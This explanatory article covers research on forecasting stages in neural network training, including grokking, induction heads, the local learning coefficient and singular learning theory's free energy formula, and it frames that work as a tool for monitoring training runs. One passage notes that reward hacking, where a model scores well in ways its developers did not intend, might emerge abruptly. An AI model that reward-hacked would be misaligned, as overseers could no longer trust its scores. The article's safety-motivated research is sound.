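# Forecasting Developmental Stages in Neural Network Training

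## What a developmental stage is and what it means to forecast one

A developmental stage is a period of training in which a neural network's internal structure or capabilities change in one characteristic way. The transitions between stages are comparatively fast. Researchers mostly identify stages after the fact, by examining saved copies of the network. Forecasting a stage means predicting that a transition is coming, roughly when it will happen, and what structure it will bring.

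Much of this work belongs to developmental interpretability, a field that studies how structure forms in neural networks during training. Its mathematics comes largely from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

### A training run

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, the computer runs the network on some examples and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. Gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch at each step rather than all the data, which takes less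 computation but makes the adjustments noisier.

Many runs also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so a weight stays large only if updates from the data keep counteracting the shrinkage. A seed fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Running the same settings with a different seed is the closest thing here to repeating an experiment.

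A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in the run. Checkpoints matter because the usual record of training, a plot of loss against steps, is a poor guide to stages. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* notes, for example, that loss can stay almost constant for many steps before it falls, so a person watching may conclude too early that training has finished.

### Two examples

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. The standard task is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by, say, 97. With 97, there are 9,409 possible pairs of inputs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains a network on 1,882 of these pairs and tests it on the other 7,527. The network soon gets the training pairs right but fails on the test pairs. Much later, with no visible change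 in between, test accuracy climbs to nearly perfect. The grokking delay is the time between fitting the training pairs and this rise in test accuracy.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. In their most dramatic example, on modular division, training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, while accuracy on unseen pairs hardly moved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. They turned weight decay off for that run to show how late generalization can begin. The delay can be far shorter with weight decay on. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) trained models on modular addition, and test accuracy passed 99% at about step 3,400 on average with a weight decay of 1, and by about step 1,500 with a weight decay of 2.

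The other example comes from language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and learn to predict the next token. Most are transformers, networks whose attention heads let them use information from earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the predicted probability of the token that followed it. For example, if a story has already mentioned Mrs Dursley, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

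Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into the run, perhaps 1–2% of the way through for a large model. In the same window, the models became much better at using a long context, and then stopped improving by that measure. They also got worse at some predictions, such as a first mention of "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley". The change left a small bump in the loss curve, which is unusual because the loss averages over so many predictions that most new abilities, including arithmetic, would be invisible there.

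Olsson and colleagues had a safety reason for studying this change closely. If copying can appear this abruptly, so might an undesired behaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its developers did not intend. Developers can extrapolate from their last measurements during a quiet stage, but this fails at a transition. This is why alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to behave as people intend, want forecasts. A developer who expects a change can save more checkpoints around it, prepare tests, or stop the run beforehand. Some dangerous abilities may well arrive gradually, but those are easier to anticipate.

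### Three meanings of "phase transition"

People often call these changes phase transitions, and they mean at least three things by it.

In singular learning theory, "phase transition" has an exact meaning that doesn't involve a training run. Bayesian learning starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it on data to get the posterior. A phase transition occurs when most of the posterior probability moves from one region of weights to another as the number of data points n grows, which can happen quite suddenly. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a tiny network that squeezes six features into two dimensions, where the important solutions arrange the weights as regular polygons. They calculated that the posterior should switch from a pentagon to a hexagon at about n = 600,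 and when they sampled from it, the switch appeared between 600 and 700.

In an actual training run, time is measured in training steps, and the transitions are of a different kind. Chen and colleagues call a transition dynamical when the weights move from near one critical point of the loss (a place where the slope is zero) to near another. Such a transition is usually pictured as an escape from a saddle, a critical point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. A Bayesian transition need not have a corresponding dynamical one. SGD took the same tiny network through several polygon arrangements, but Chen and colleagues never saw it go from the pentagon to the hexagon, the most distinctive transition in their Bayesian results. A correct calculation about the posterior is therefore not enough to forecast a training run.

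The term "phase transition" is also used loosely for any sharp bend in a curve. Olsson and colleagues use "phase change" this way, tentatively comparing it to melting ice. But a sharp bend can come from the metric. Suppose a test counts an answer as right only when the correct token is the model's most probable choice. The probability of that token can rise smoothly for thousands of steps, and the score will still jump from 0 to 1 when the token becomes the most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) holds that many reported jumps are partly due to the choice of metric or the mixture of tasks, and that some are real transitions. The plain word "transition" means a comparatively rapid change between two stages and leaves open which explanation applies.

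### Levels of foresight

Claims to foresee a transition differ a good deal in what they require and how early they come.

| Level | Information needed | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|
| Detection afterward | Checkpoints from both sides of the transition | After the transition, often after the whole run |
| Detection under way | Frequent live measurements and a threshold for what counts as change | During the transition |
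| Warning signal | A live measurement of something that changes before the behaviour does | Before the transition, once the run has come fairly close |
| Fitted forecast | A formula, constants estimated on other runs, and the new run's settings or early measurements | Before the run or early in it |
| Derived forecast | The data, the architecture and the initialization, with mathematics linking them to training | Before any training |

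*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a prime example of detecting stages after they occur. The researchers trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how degenerate the loss surface is around a set of weights, at successive checkpoints. They placed stage boundaries where the LLC curve levelled off, which gave five stages. Identifying a plateau requires data from both sides of it, so the method can find a boundary only after training has passed it. The method also divides the formation of the induction circuit into two stages, whereas Olsson and colleagues treat it as a single change, so the number of stages in a run depends partly on how they are measured.

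A narrower kind of detection finds only when one ability appeared. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) does this for Pythia, a family of public language models released with 154 checkpoints each. It uses binary search, which tests a checkpoint in the middle, discards half the run, and repeats, so most checkpoints never need testing. The search is reliable only if the model keeps an ability once it has gained it. That was true for the tasks in the paper, but Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found that a 70-million-parameter Pythia model lost more than half of its induction score late in training.

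Detecting a transition under way is easily confused with warning of it in advance, and Howe illustrates the difference most clearly. Howe trained thirty small transformers, differing only in their seeds, on an artificial language that rewards induction. Each acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm triggered when training loss fell below a chosen value ranked the runs almost perfectly from earliest to latest, but its median lead time was 50 steps, and in the worst case it went off 25 steps late. Howe calls this a "nowcast". A second alarm, based on the previous-token head, a simpler attention head that induction heads build on, ranked the runs equally well and gave a median of 975 steps' notice, about 15% of the training up to the transition.

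*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) gives a clear example of a fitted forecast. It estimates one constant on five Pythia models, freezes it, and uses it to predict the emergence of induction in six others, with a median error of 5%. Some formulas that seem to belong higher in the table are also fitted forecasts. According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), the grokking delay grows with the logarithm of a ratio: the squared size of the weights when the network has memorized its data, divided by their squared size once it has generalized. This law has a proof, but the generalizing weights do not exist yet in the run being forecast, so their size has to come from earlier runs unless someone can calculate it.

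Forecasts derived from theory are rarer. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) simplified the task and the transformer enough to prove that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights. In this simplified setting, the time until an induction head emerges grows as the square of the context length, so doubling the context length should roughly quadruple the time. This relationship alone is not enough to predict the training step at which the head will emerge.

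### Whether, when and what

A forecast can be about whether a transition will happen, when it will happen, or what structure it will produce. Being able to predict one of these helps little in predicting the others.

Forecasting whether a stage will occur is sometimes easy. An induction head depends on attention heads in two layers working together, so an ordinary one-layer transformer will not form one. Other cases are less clear. In experiments by Power and colleagues, the network never generalized on some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, within its budget of steps, even when trained on 95% of the operation's table. On an accuracy plot, a run that will never grok can look the same as one that will grok after another hundred thousand steps.

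Most of the published numbers concern when a stage occurs, which can vary with the random seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* covers ten seeds at each model size, and the same ability appeared at different points in different runs. A formula that uses only the settings, and not the seed, must predict the same time for all ten runs, so the spread between seeds puts a lower limit on its error, however good the theory.

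What structure will appear is the hardest of the three to forecast. Howe could predict when induction would appear because earlier researchers had already worked out what an induction head is and which simpler head precedes it. For most abilities, researchers know of no such precursor. Chen and colleagues could list candidate structures beforehand, but only because their network is small enough to solve analytically.

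### Judging a forecast

A rule tuned on a set of runs will look good on those runs, so it has to be tested on others, preferably ones that did not exist when the forecaster froze the rule. Howe tested a rule this way. Once the previous-token alarm goes off, the rule predicts a 300-step interval in which induction will arrive. Induction arrived within the predicted interval in all ten new runs of a wider network trained on less repetitive data, and in nine of ten runs with a new artificial language.

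Such results are easier to judge against a simple baseline. The original thirty runs all fell within 1,750 steps of one another, so always guessing the midpoint of that range would never have missed by more than 875 steps. Howe's interval clearly beats that. It is harder to give full credit to the 5% error in *The Kinetics of Training*. Five of its six test models were Pythia variants trained on deduplicated data. Howe separately probed five Pythia models, some standard and some deduplicated, and found that all five acquired induction at about 2.1 billion tokens. If that holds across the family, predicting the same token count as in the earlier models would also have worked well.

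A forecasting method's lead time should be reported alongside its accuracy, as Howe's loss alarm shows. Its false alarm rate should be too, and measuring that requires runs in which the transition never happens. Wang and colleagues report all three for a grokking alarm based on how badly a simple linear model reproduces recent changes in the network's outputs. Their main test had five runs that grokked and twelve that did not. The alarm detected four of the five transitions, with a median lead of 1,068 steps (95% interval 142 to 2,426). It also went off in six of the twelve runs that did not grok, so six of its ten alarms were false. The same rule detected no transitions in another group of seeds.

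Runs without the transition can be hard to find, so Howe created them, for instance by removing all repetition from the data so that induction would be of no use. The previous-token alarm did not go off in those runs. Howe then built a language in which previous-token heads are useful for another reason, again with induction blocked, and the alarm went off in all ten runs. Also requiring an early behavioural sign at the same moment fixed these false alarms.

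The last criterion is how much compute a forecast takes compared with training the network and observing the result. Wang and colleagues ran their grokking experiments on a laptop graphics card, and at that scale a forecast that needs thirty calibration runs saves no compute. The comparison is different for the largest language models. Howe points out that a frontier lab has one run of its model, and no companion runs in which the ability could not form. The lab must base any forecast on smaller models, theory, or the early part of the run itself. *The Kinetics of Training* includes a forecast of the last kind that needs little compute. It uses a single attention score, read at step 512, when 0.36% of training is done and the ability is still absent. With this method, the median error rises from 5% to 12.8%.

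## Finding stages in saved checkpoints

Even a small transformer has millions of weights, and nobody can recognize a stage by looking at them. Researchers instead reduce each checkpoint to a few numbers and plot them over the training run. Most of these numbers measure something specific, such as how much an attention head attends to the previous token, so they only reveal structure that someone has thought to look for. The local learning coefficient (LLC) requires only the loss, so it can reveal changes that nobody expected, although someone then has to work out what changed.

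### What the local learning coefficient measures

Take a set of weights w* at a local minimum of the loss, where no small change to the weights makes the loss any lower. Pick a small tolerance ε and consider all the nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Call their volume V(ε). As ε gets smaller this volume shrinks, roughly according to

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. If λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby weights do almost as well as w* even under a strict tolerance.

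For example, suppose a model has two weights and its loss exceeds its minimum by w₁² + w₂². The weights within tolerance ε then fill a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε, so the LLC is 1. This is the regular case, in which the loss curves upward in every direction. Each weight contributes ½, so a regular model with d weights has an LLC of d/2.

If the excess loss is instead w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, the bottom is much flatter. The area within tolerance is then proportional to √ε, so the LLC is only ½. Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the disc to a ten-thousandth of its area, but shrinks the flatter region only to a hundredth.

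The LLC differs from curvature, though people easily confuse the two. A steeper bowl, such as 100w₁² + 100w₂², has a smaller area within tolerance, but the exponent is still 1. Both w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ have zero curvature at the origin, yet their LLCs are ½ and ¼. Hoogland and colleagues stress this distinction because many older measures of flatness rely on the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives, which is identical for those two functions at the origin.

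The LLC is more accurately thought of as half the number of weights effectively in use, where weights that matter only a little count partially. It is therefore also a measure of complexity, and serves as one in the free energy, which singular learning theory uses to compare regions of weights.

### Estimating it from a checkpoint

Nobody can measure a volume in three million dimensions directly. Hoogland and colleagues use a method that Edmund Lau and others introduced in 2023, which jostles the weights at random and measures how much the loss rises. For each checkpoint w*, it goes like this:

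1. Calculate the loss at w*.
2. Start a random walk at w*. Every step combines a small move downhill on a batch of data, a pull back towards w*, and random noise.
3. Average the loss over the walk, and over several independent walks.
4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply the difference by nβ.

Here n is the number of data points, and β, the inverse temperature, controls how strongly the loss holds the noise in check. In symbols,

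LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss on the walk − loss at w*)

We can see why this recovers the exponent if we ignore the pull towards w*. A walk that has settled down then visits weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβ × loss). In a direction where the loss is quadratic, this raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), however steep the sides are. In a quartic direction, the increase is 1/(4nβ). Multiplying these increases by nβ gives ½ and ¼, as before.

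In theory, β should be 1/log n, but with a large dataset this forces the walk to take tiny steps, so Hoogland and colleagues replaced n with the batch size. For their language model, they ran 20 walks of 200 steps at each checkpoint, which took about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor for a single training run. They used the same random noise at every checkpoint, which smooths the curve without changing its overall shape.

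The estimate diverges if the downhill moves are too large. If the steps are too small, the walk ends before the estimate has settled. If the pull towards w* is too weak, the walk escapes to somewhere with a lower loss, which lowers the estimate and can even make it negative. Hoogland and colleagues chose their settings by trying many combinations on final checkpoints, then checked them on some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier. This approach would be difficult to use when estimating the LLC during a live run, because there is no final checkpoint to tune on.

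A more basic problem is that the definition assumes w* is a local minimum. A checkpoint from the middle of training isn't one, since the loss is still falling, so the walk should move downhill, away from it. In practice, a strong enough pull keeps the walk in place and the estimates are stable, but no theory explains why they should be meaningful. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post that accompanies the paper, calls this "a slight sleight of hand". Its working hypothesis is that the network is at a critical point for some subset of the data while it is still improving on the rest. For now, the case for using the LLC in mid-training is empirical, since its turning points coincide with changes that other measurements confirm.

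### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues looked for such coincidences in two networks. One is the two-layer transformer language model from the previous section, which has about 3 million parameters and was trained for 50,000 steps. The other has about 50,000 parameters and performs linear regression. Each input is a list of (x, y) pairs related by a linear rule plus noise, and the rule changes from one list to the next. To predict the next y, the model has to work out the rule from the earlier pairs. This is a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model gets better at a task by using material in its input, with no change to its weights.

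To place the boundaries, they fitted a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. A boundary is a critical point of this curve, where the slope is zero. Sometimes the slope gets close to zero without reaching it, so they also had to set a tolerance. The boundaries depend on this tolerance, the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints and the use of a logarithm. Once those are fixed, a program can find the stages without further human judgment.

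It found five stages in each network. LM stands for the language model and LR for linear regression.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the researchers matched it with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams: predicting from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens; use of position |
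| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Best prediction that ignores the earlier pairs |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many normalization weights fall to zero; worse on unusually large inputs |
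| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing significant |

Some of these matches are close. The model's predictions came nearest to pure bigram statistics at the boundary between LM1 and LM2. Deleting the positional embedding, the part of the network that records where in the text a token sits, made the loss noticeably worse only after that boundary.

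In some stages the LLC fell, meaning that the network became simpler. In LR3 and LR4 the LLC dropped by 56.4 in total while the loss barely moved, so the loss alone would have given little sign of a change. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that part of the drop comes from the normalization weights falling to zero, since the output then no longer depends on many of the other weights. They have no such explanation for LM3, which the accompanying post calls "mysterious". These drops also don't fit the best-known theories of staged learning, in which networks grow steadily more complex.

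Measurements that take less compute would have missed much of this. In the regression model, Hessian-based statistics revealed only one of the four boundaries, while the loss clearly showed two.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, used a second method to check the stage boundaries. The researchers recorded the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at every checkpoint, compressed them to a few dimensions, and looked for sharp turns in the resulting path. In the language model, they found turns at about steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000. The agreement is looser in the regression model. LR1 ends at step 1,000, but the turn they matched to it came at step 2,500, and the last turn came at step 168,900, well inside LR4. A random walk can also produce curves with similar turns, so this is fairly weak support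 for the boundaries.

Repeating the runs is a better check. The regression model went through the same five stages with all five seeds. The language model always went through LM1 to LM4, but in three of the five runs LM5 split into further stages. The estimates are noisy that late in training, and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusion from the split.

### What the curve shows while a run is under way

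All of these boundaries come from finished runs. Someone estimating the LLC during training might not spot one until long after it had passed. The language model's LLC had risen by 48.9 by step 6,500, then fell by only 1.57 over the next 2,000 steps. A fall that small is hard to tell from noise at first, so much of LM3 would be over before the observer could be confident that the LLC was falling. Smoothing adds to the delay, because the fitted value at step 6,500 depends on estimates from later steps.

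The boundaries mark the points where a structure finishes forming, so even an observer who spotted the end of LM4 immediately would find the induction heads already in place.

The observer also wouldn't know what had formed. To fill in the table's last column, the researchers devised a separate test for each candidate: comparisons with bigram frequencies, scores for particular attention patterns, and experiments that removed one part of the network. They knew to try the attention scores because Olsson and colleagues had already described induction heads. Where they had no good candidate, as in LM5, the stage remains uninterpreted.

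With hindsight, two things in the language model look like advance notice. The first is the dip in the LLC during LM3, just before the induction heads form. Such a dip may not be a reliable alarm, because the regression model's LLC fell twice after the model had learned to use its context, and the researchers found no new ability afterwards.

The other is more promising. During LM2, the heads that would later form the induction circuit had already begun to compose, meaning that one head used another's output as input. The researchers could not yet measure any corresponding change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Someone watching a training run live could calculate composition scores for every pair of heads, but would already have to know that composition between a certain kind of pair tends to produce an induction head.

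*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., July 2023) set out the new field's research agenda. In the comments, Mikhail Samin asked the field's founders whether they expected to find the conditions for a transition before it happened, and whether they could look at a network and see the algorithm it was going to grok. Samin suspected that a network slowly assembles the right algorithm while the algorithm still has little effect on the output, and that performance jumps only when the algorithm is nearly complete. If so, someone who notices only the jump misses most of the process.

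Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and one of the post's four authors, replied that the hunch was reasonable and called training and test performance "lagging indicators" of a transition. In the group's limited experience, the learning coefficient seemed to show sooner that a transition was under way, as in the toy model of superposition, the tiny network with the polygon arrangements. But Murfet added, "I don't know if it's early enough to detect structure formation 'when it starts'." Murfet also guessed that the transition itself contains the information needed to understand the new structure, so nobody would have to rewind training and watch it form.

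At most, that answer means a stage can be detected while it is under way. The 2024 composition scores fit Samin's hunch, since they rose one stage before the behaviour appeared, but they come from examining the attention heads directly, not from the LLC.

Outside descriptions of the field can be more ambitious. *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, lists predicting when dangerous capabilities emerge among the field's goals. The immediate aims in *Towards Developmental Interpretability* are to detect structural changes, find which weights they involve, and relate them to the rest of the network. Ideally, developers could also abort a run after detecting a bad transition, or prevent dangerous capabilities from forming at all. Prompt detection is enough for aborting a run, but prevention requires some kind of foresight, and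 the post doesn't explain how to get it.

### Whether transitions organize learning

Even perfect detection of transitions would be of limited use if the important structures formed some other way. The 2023 post adopts the working hypothesis that enough of them form in transitions, and it lists four ways the programme could fail. Transitions might account for only a small fraction of what a network learns. They might happen almost constantly, with no good way to sort the important ones from the rest. Each might involve so much of the network that researchers would have to reinterpret all of it every time. Or they might produce isolated pieces that can't be combined into an understanding of the model.

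In the discussion of *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* by Järviniemi (2024), one sceptic expected the behaviours that matter most for safety to be learned diffusely, across a large share of the weights. Such learning might not look like a transition, or it might consist of a huge number of tiny transitions of different sizes, which would average out into something messier.

The same critic had a simpler explanation for the stages in the small language model. Many abilities need several components, and each component helps little until the others exist. Progress is therefore slow at first, then fast, then slow again, so singular learning theory isn't needed to explain the S-shaped curve. The model can't learn three-token sequences before it uses positions, and can't do induction before it has previous-token heads. A developer who wants to know when a model becomes good at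 something can also just test it at each checkpoint.

Defenders of the agenda accept that this worry is real. They answer in part that transitions probably vary in size and that the largest are the easiest to see, so researchers can start with those and work down without being overwhelmed. They concede that the approach would fail if everything relevant to alignment were in transitions too small to study with reasonable resources. They have also started to measure parts of a network separately. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to show up in the LLC of a whole network, and they point to later work that estimates it for individual components and for particular kinds of data.

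The stages in which the LLC fell are the defenders' best evidence, because it's hard to see why anyone would have tested for them without the LLC curve. One proponent also reports having predicted this kind of stage from the free energy formula in mid-2023, before the group observed it. That would be a limited forecast, covering what kinds of stage can exist but not when they occur.

The critic's account seems at least as good for the small language model. The model's induction circuit formed between steps 6,500 and 17,000, about a fifth of the run, which isn't very sudden. The account also explains why Howe's previous-token alarm works. But it covers only stages whose components have already been identified, so it doesn't help with LM3's falling LLC or with abilities whose components are unknown.

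The theory is also unsettled. In another discussion, Murfet wrote that nobody had yet established Bayesian phase transitions in networks beyond toy models, but was reasonably confident that they exist. In a later review of *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Vanessa Kosoy called it one of the most interesting alignment agendas but doubted that phase transitions should be central to it. Kosoy thought that singular learning theory could be valuable for explaining why networks generalize, whether or not they learn in stages, and that it still lacks an account of how ideal Bayesian learning relates to SGD.

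### Following features through training

One way to find out how much a network learns suddenly is to track many of its features at once. Features are directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to something recognizable, such as a particular word or the idea of a magazine. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) tracked features in two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

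Their tool is a crosscoder, which takes the activity of one layer at 32 checkpoints run on the same text and learns a single dictionary of features that can reconstruct the activity at all 32. Each feature has a separate strength at each checkpoint. If a feature doesn't exist yet at some checkpoint, training the crosscoder pushes its strength there towards zero, so a plot of the strengths shows when the feature appeared and whether it lasted.

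Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random starting weights, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. The others began to form at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and peaked at various times afterwards. Most features also changed direction at about step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

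These results partly support both sides of the dispute. Many features started to form at about the same time, which looks like a large-scale transition. But the time each one took to reach full strength varied widely, and Ge and colleagues conclude that gradual and abrupt formation coexist. Studying only the abrupt cases would miss much of what these models learned. The date of the transition is also approximate, because Pythia's public checkpoints jump from step 512 to step 1,000 and then to 2,000. A change "around step 1,000" could have happened anywhere in a fairly wide window.

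The order in which features appear might help with forecasting. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and more complex features tended to peak later. The correlation was 0.31, so complexity accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in timing. Particular types of features appeared in a clearer order. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction features mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order is expected, but the second range covers most of the training run.

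A crosscoder is also retrospective, because it learns its dictionary from early and late checkpoints together. The strength it assigns to a feature at step 1,000 therefore depends partly on the model at step 143,000. A crosscoder trained only on the early checkpoints might find different features.

### Following the influence of training data

Data attribution estimates how much a given training example affects what a network does with another example. Standard methods give one estimate for the whole training run. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that the estimate should change from stage to stage, and that it should change most at transitions.

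They estimate influence with the same sort of random walk used for the LLC. As the weights move around a checkpoint, the loss on each example goes up and down. Training on one example helps with another if their losses tend to rise and fall together, and hurts if they tend to move in opposite directions.

The prediction about transitions comes from a short calculation. Suppose the posterior is moving from region U to region V, and a share p of it has already arrived in V. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j then has two parts. One is the average covariance within each region. The other is

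p(1 − p) × (difference in loss on i between U and V) × (difference in loss on j between U and V)

This extra term disappears when p is 0 or 1 and is largest when p is ½, so influence can spike in the middle of a transition. Influence can also change sign, such as when moving to V improves one example and worsens the other. The spike is biggest for the examples on which the two regions differ most, so it gives a clue about which data the transition concerns, unlike the LLC of a whole network.

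To test this, Lee and colleagues used a small network that learns facts about animals and plants. It first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then finer categories. Early on, training on "dog" helped the network with "sparrow", because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, training on "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". Influence peaked when the network learned to split the categories. The researchers also retrained the network with an example left out for a short period, which had the largest effect when that period coincided with the example's peak in influence.

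Pythia models behaved similarly. The influence of induction patterns on one another began to grow at around step 128, strengthened for about 30,000 steps, and then declined. Opening and closing brackets at first helped each other but soon began to hinder each other, as the model learned to tell them apart. In a small language model trained from scratch, giving induction patterns more weight just as the circuit began to form sped up the formation of induction heads much more than doing so earlier. Knowing when a stage begins would therefore help people steer training as well as monitor it.

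Influence might give slightly more notice than a turning point in the LLC. When a share p = 0.1 of the posterior has moved to the new region, p(1 − p) is 0.09, more than a third of its maximum of 0.25. But a training run is a single path through the weights, so it has no such share p. Lee and colleagues name the link between Bayesian learning and SGD as the main theoretical gap in their work. Their calculation also concerns a transition that has already started.

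These studies differ considerably on when Pythia models learn induction. Measured by influence, it starts at around step 128. In Howe's probes, it appears at 2.1 billion tokens, or about step 1,000 (each Pythia step covers about 2.1 million tokens). Most of the induction features that Ge and colleagues found arose after step 10,000. Differences between the models may explain some of this, but the methods also measure different things: an early effect on the loss, a working ability, and a recognizable direction in one middle layer. Anyone forecasting when induction will appear has to specify which one they mean, because the dates differ by a factor of almost a hundred.

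## What singular learning theory predicts

The measurements in the previous section detect a stage only after at least part of it has happened. Singular learning theory also supplies a formula that could, in principle, predict when a stage will begin. The formula uses the loss and the LLC of two regions of weights to calculate how much data a Bayesian learner needs before it switches from one region to the other. It is hard to get those numbers early enough, and to relate a Bayesian learner to a network that learns by gradient descent.

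### The free energy formula

Bayesian learning gives each setting of the weights a posterior probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−n × loss), where n is the number of data points and the loss is averaged over them. An extra loss of 0.01 hardly matters with ten data points, but with 10,000 it divides a setting's posterior probability by e¹⁰⁰.

A region's probability is the total of the shares inside it, so it depends on how many of its weights fit well as much as on how well the best ones fit. Only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the region's lowest loss, L, contribute much. The volume of weights within a tolerance ε is roughly ε^LLC, as the previous section explained, so within 1/n it is roughly n^(−LLC). The region's total comes to about

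exp(−n·L) × n^(−LLC)

The free energy F is minus the natural logarithm of this total:

F ≈ n·L + LLC·log n

The region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. The first term, n·L, is the total loss over the data and penalizes a poor fit. The second term penalizes complexity, because a region with a high LLC has few good weights when the tolerance is strict. The first term grows in proportion to n and the second grows much more slowly, so a simple region can have the lower free energy when data are scarce, but a more accurate region eventually does as n increases.

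For example, a simple region might have a loss of 0.06 and an LLC of 10, while a complex one might have a loss of 0.05 and an LLC of 15.

| Data points (n) | Free energy of the simple region | Free energy of the complex region |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 129.1 | 153.6 |
| 4,170 | 333.6 | 333.5 |
| 10,000 | 692.1 | 638.2 |

The switch happens when the gain in accuracy equals the complexity penalty, so 0.01·n = 5·log n, which gives n of about 4,170. It is fairly abrupt because free energy is logarithmic, so small differences in it correspond to large ratios of probability. At n = 3,670 the simple region is still about 80 times as probable as the complex one, and by n = 4,670 the odds have reversed.

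The formula also constrains the order of stages. At any switch, n/log n equals the LLC gap divided by the loss gap. Since n/log n grows with n, each switch in a sequence must add more LLC per unit of loss removed than the one before it. Chen and colleagues derived this rule and saw the same pattern in the sequences of polygons their tiny network went through.

If a region has both a lower loss and a lower LLC than its rival, it has the lower free energy at every n (ignoring some smaller terms), so the theory predicts no switch between them. But Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer went through two stages in which the LLC fell and the loss fell slightly. If the formula applies there, a Bayesian learner would have favoured the later weights from the start, so the delay in reaching them must come from the training process.

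### What a forecaster has to know

Calculating a switch between two regions requires the loss and the LLC of each. The forecaster must first know that the second region exists, and can't learn this from a network that hasn't reached it. The LLC estimator can't find the region either, because it starts a random walk from a particular set of weights, and the forecaster doesn't yet have weights in that region. These could come from an earlier run, but the result would then be a fitted forecast. Otherwise, the forecaster has to solve the loss mathematically, which is feasible only for very small or very regular networks.

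The two main terms may also not be enough. The full formula has smaller terms, including a constant that depends on the prior, and these can matter a good deal at the moderate n where a switch happens. In Chen and colleagues' network, for example, the pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. (The hexagon pins down three more parameters, and each adds ½.) These numbers alone put the switch at about n = 445. But the prior in this experiment favours small weights, and the hexagon's are larger, which adds 2.75 to its free energy. Including that moves the switch to n = 601, the forecast that sampling confirmed. Leaving out the constant would have put the forecast about a quarter too low, even in a network simple enough to solve exactly.

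### Data points and training steps

A bigger problem is that n counts data points, while a training run proceeds in steps. In one set of Chen and colleagues' SGD runs, the dataset had 1,000 points, and training went through it 4,500 times. Every quantity in the formula stayed fixed throughout, yet some networks moved from one polygon to another.

SGD never went from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the formula implies that the hexagon should have roughly 1,700 times the posterior probability of the pentagon at n = 1,000. The posterior takes in all possible weights, however far apart they are, while SGD only follows the slope at its current position, so a barrier can keep it from reaching the more probable solution indefinitely.

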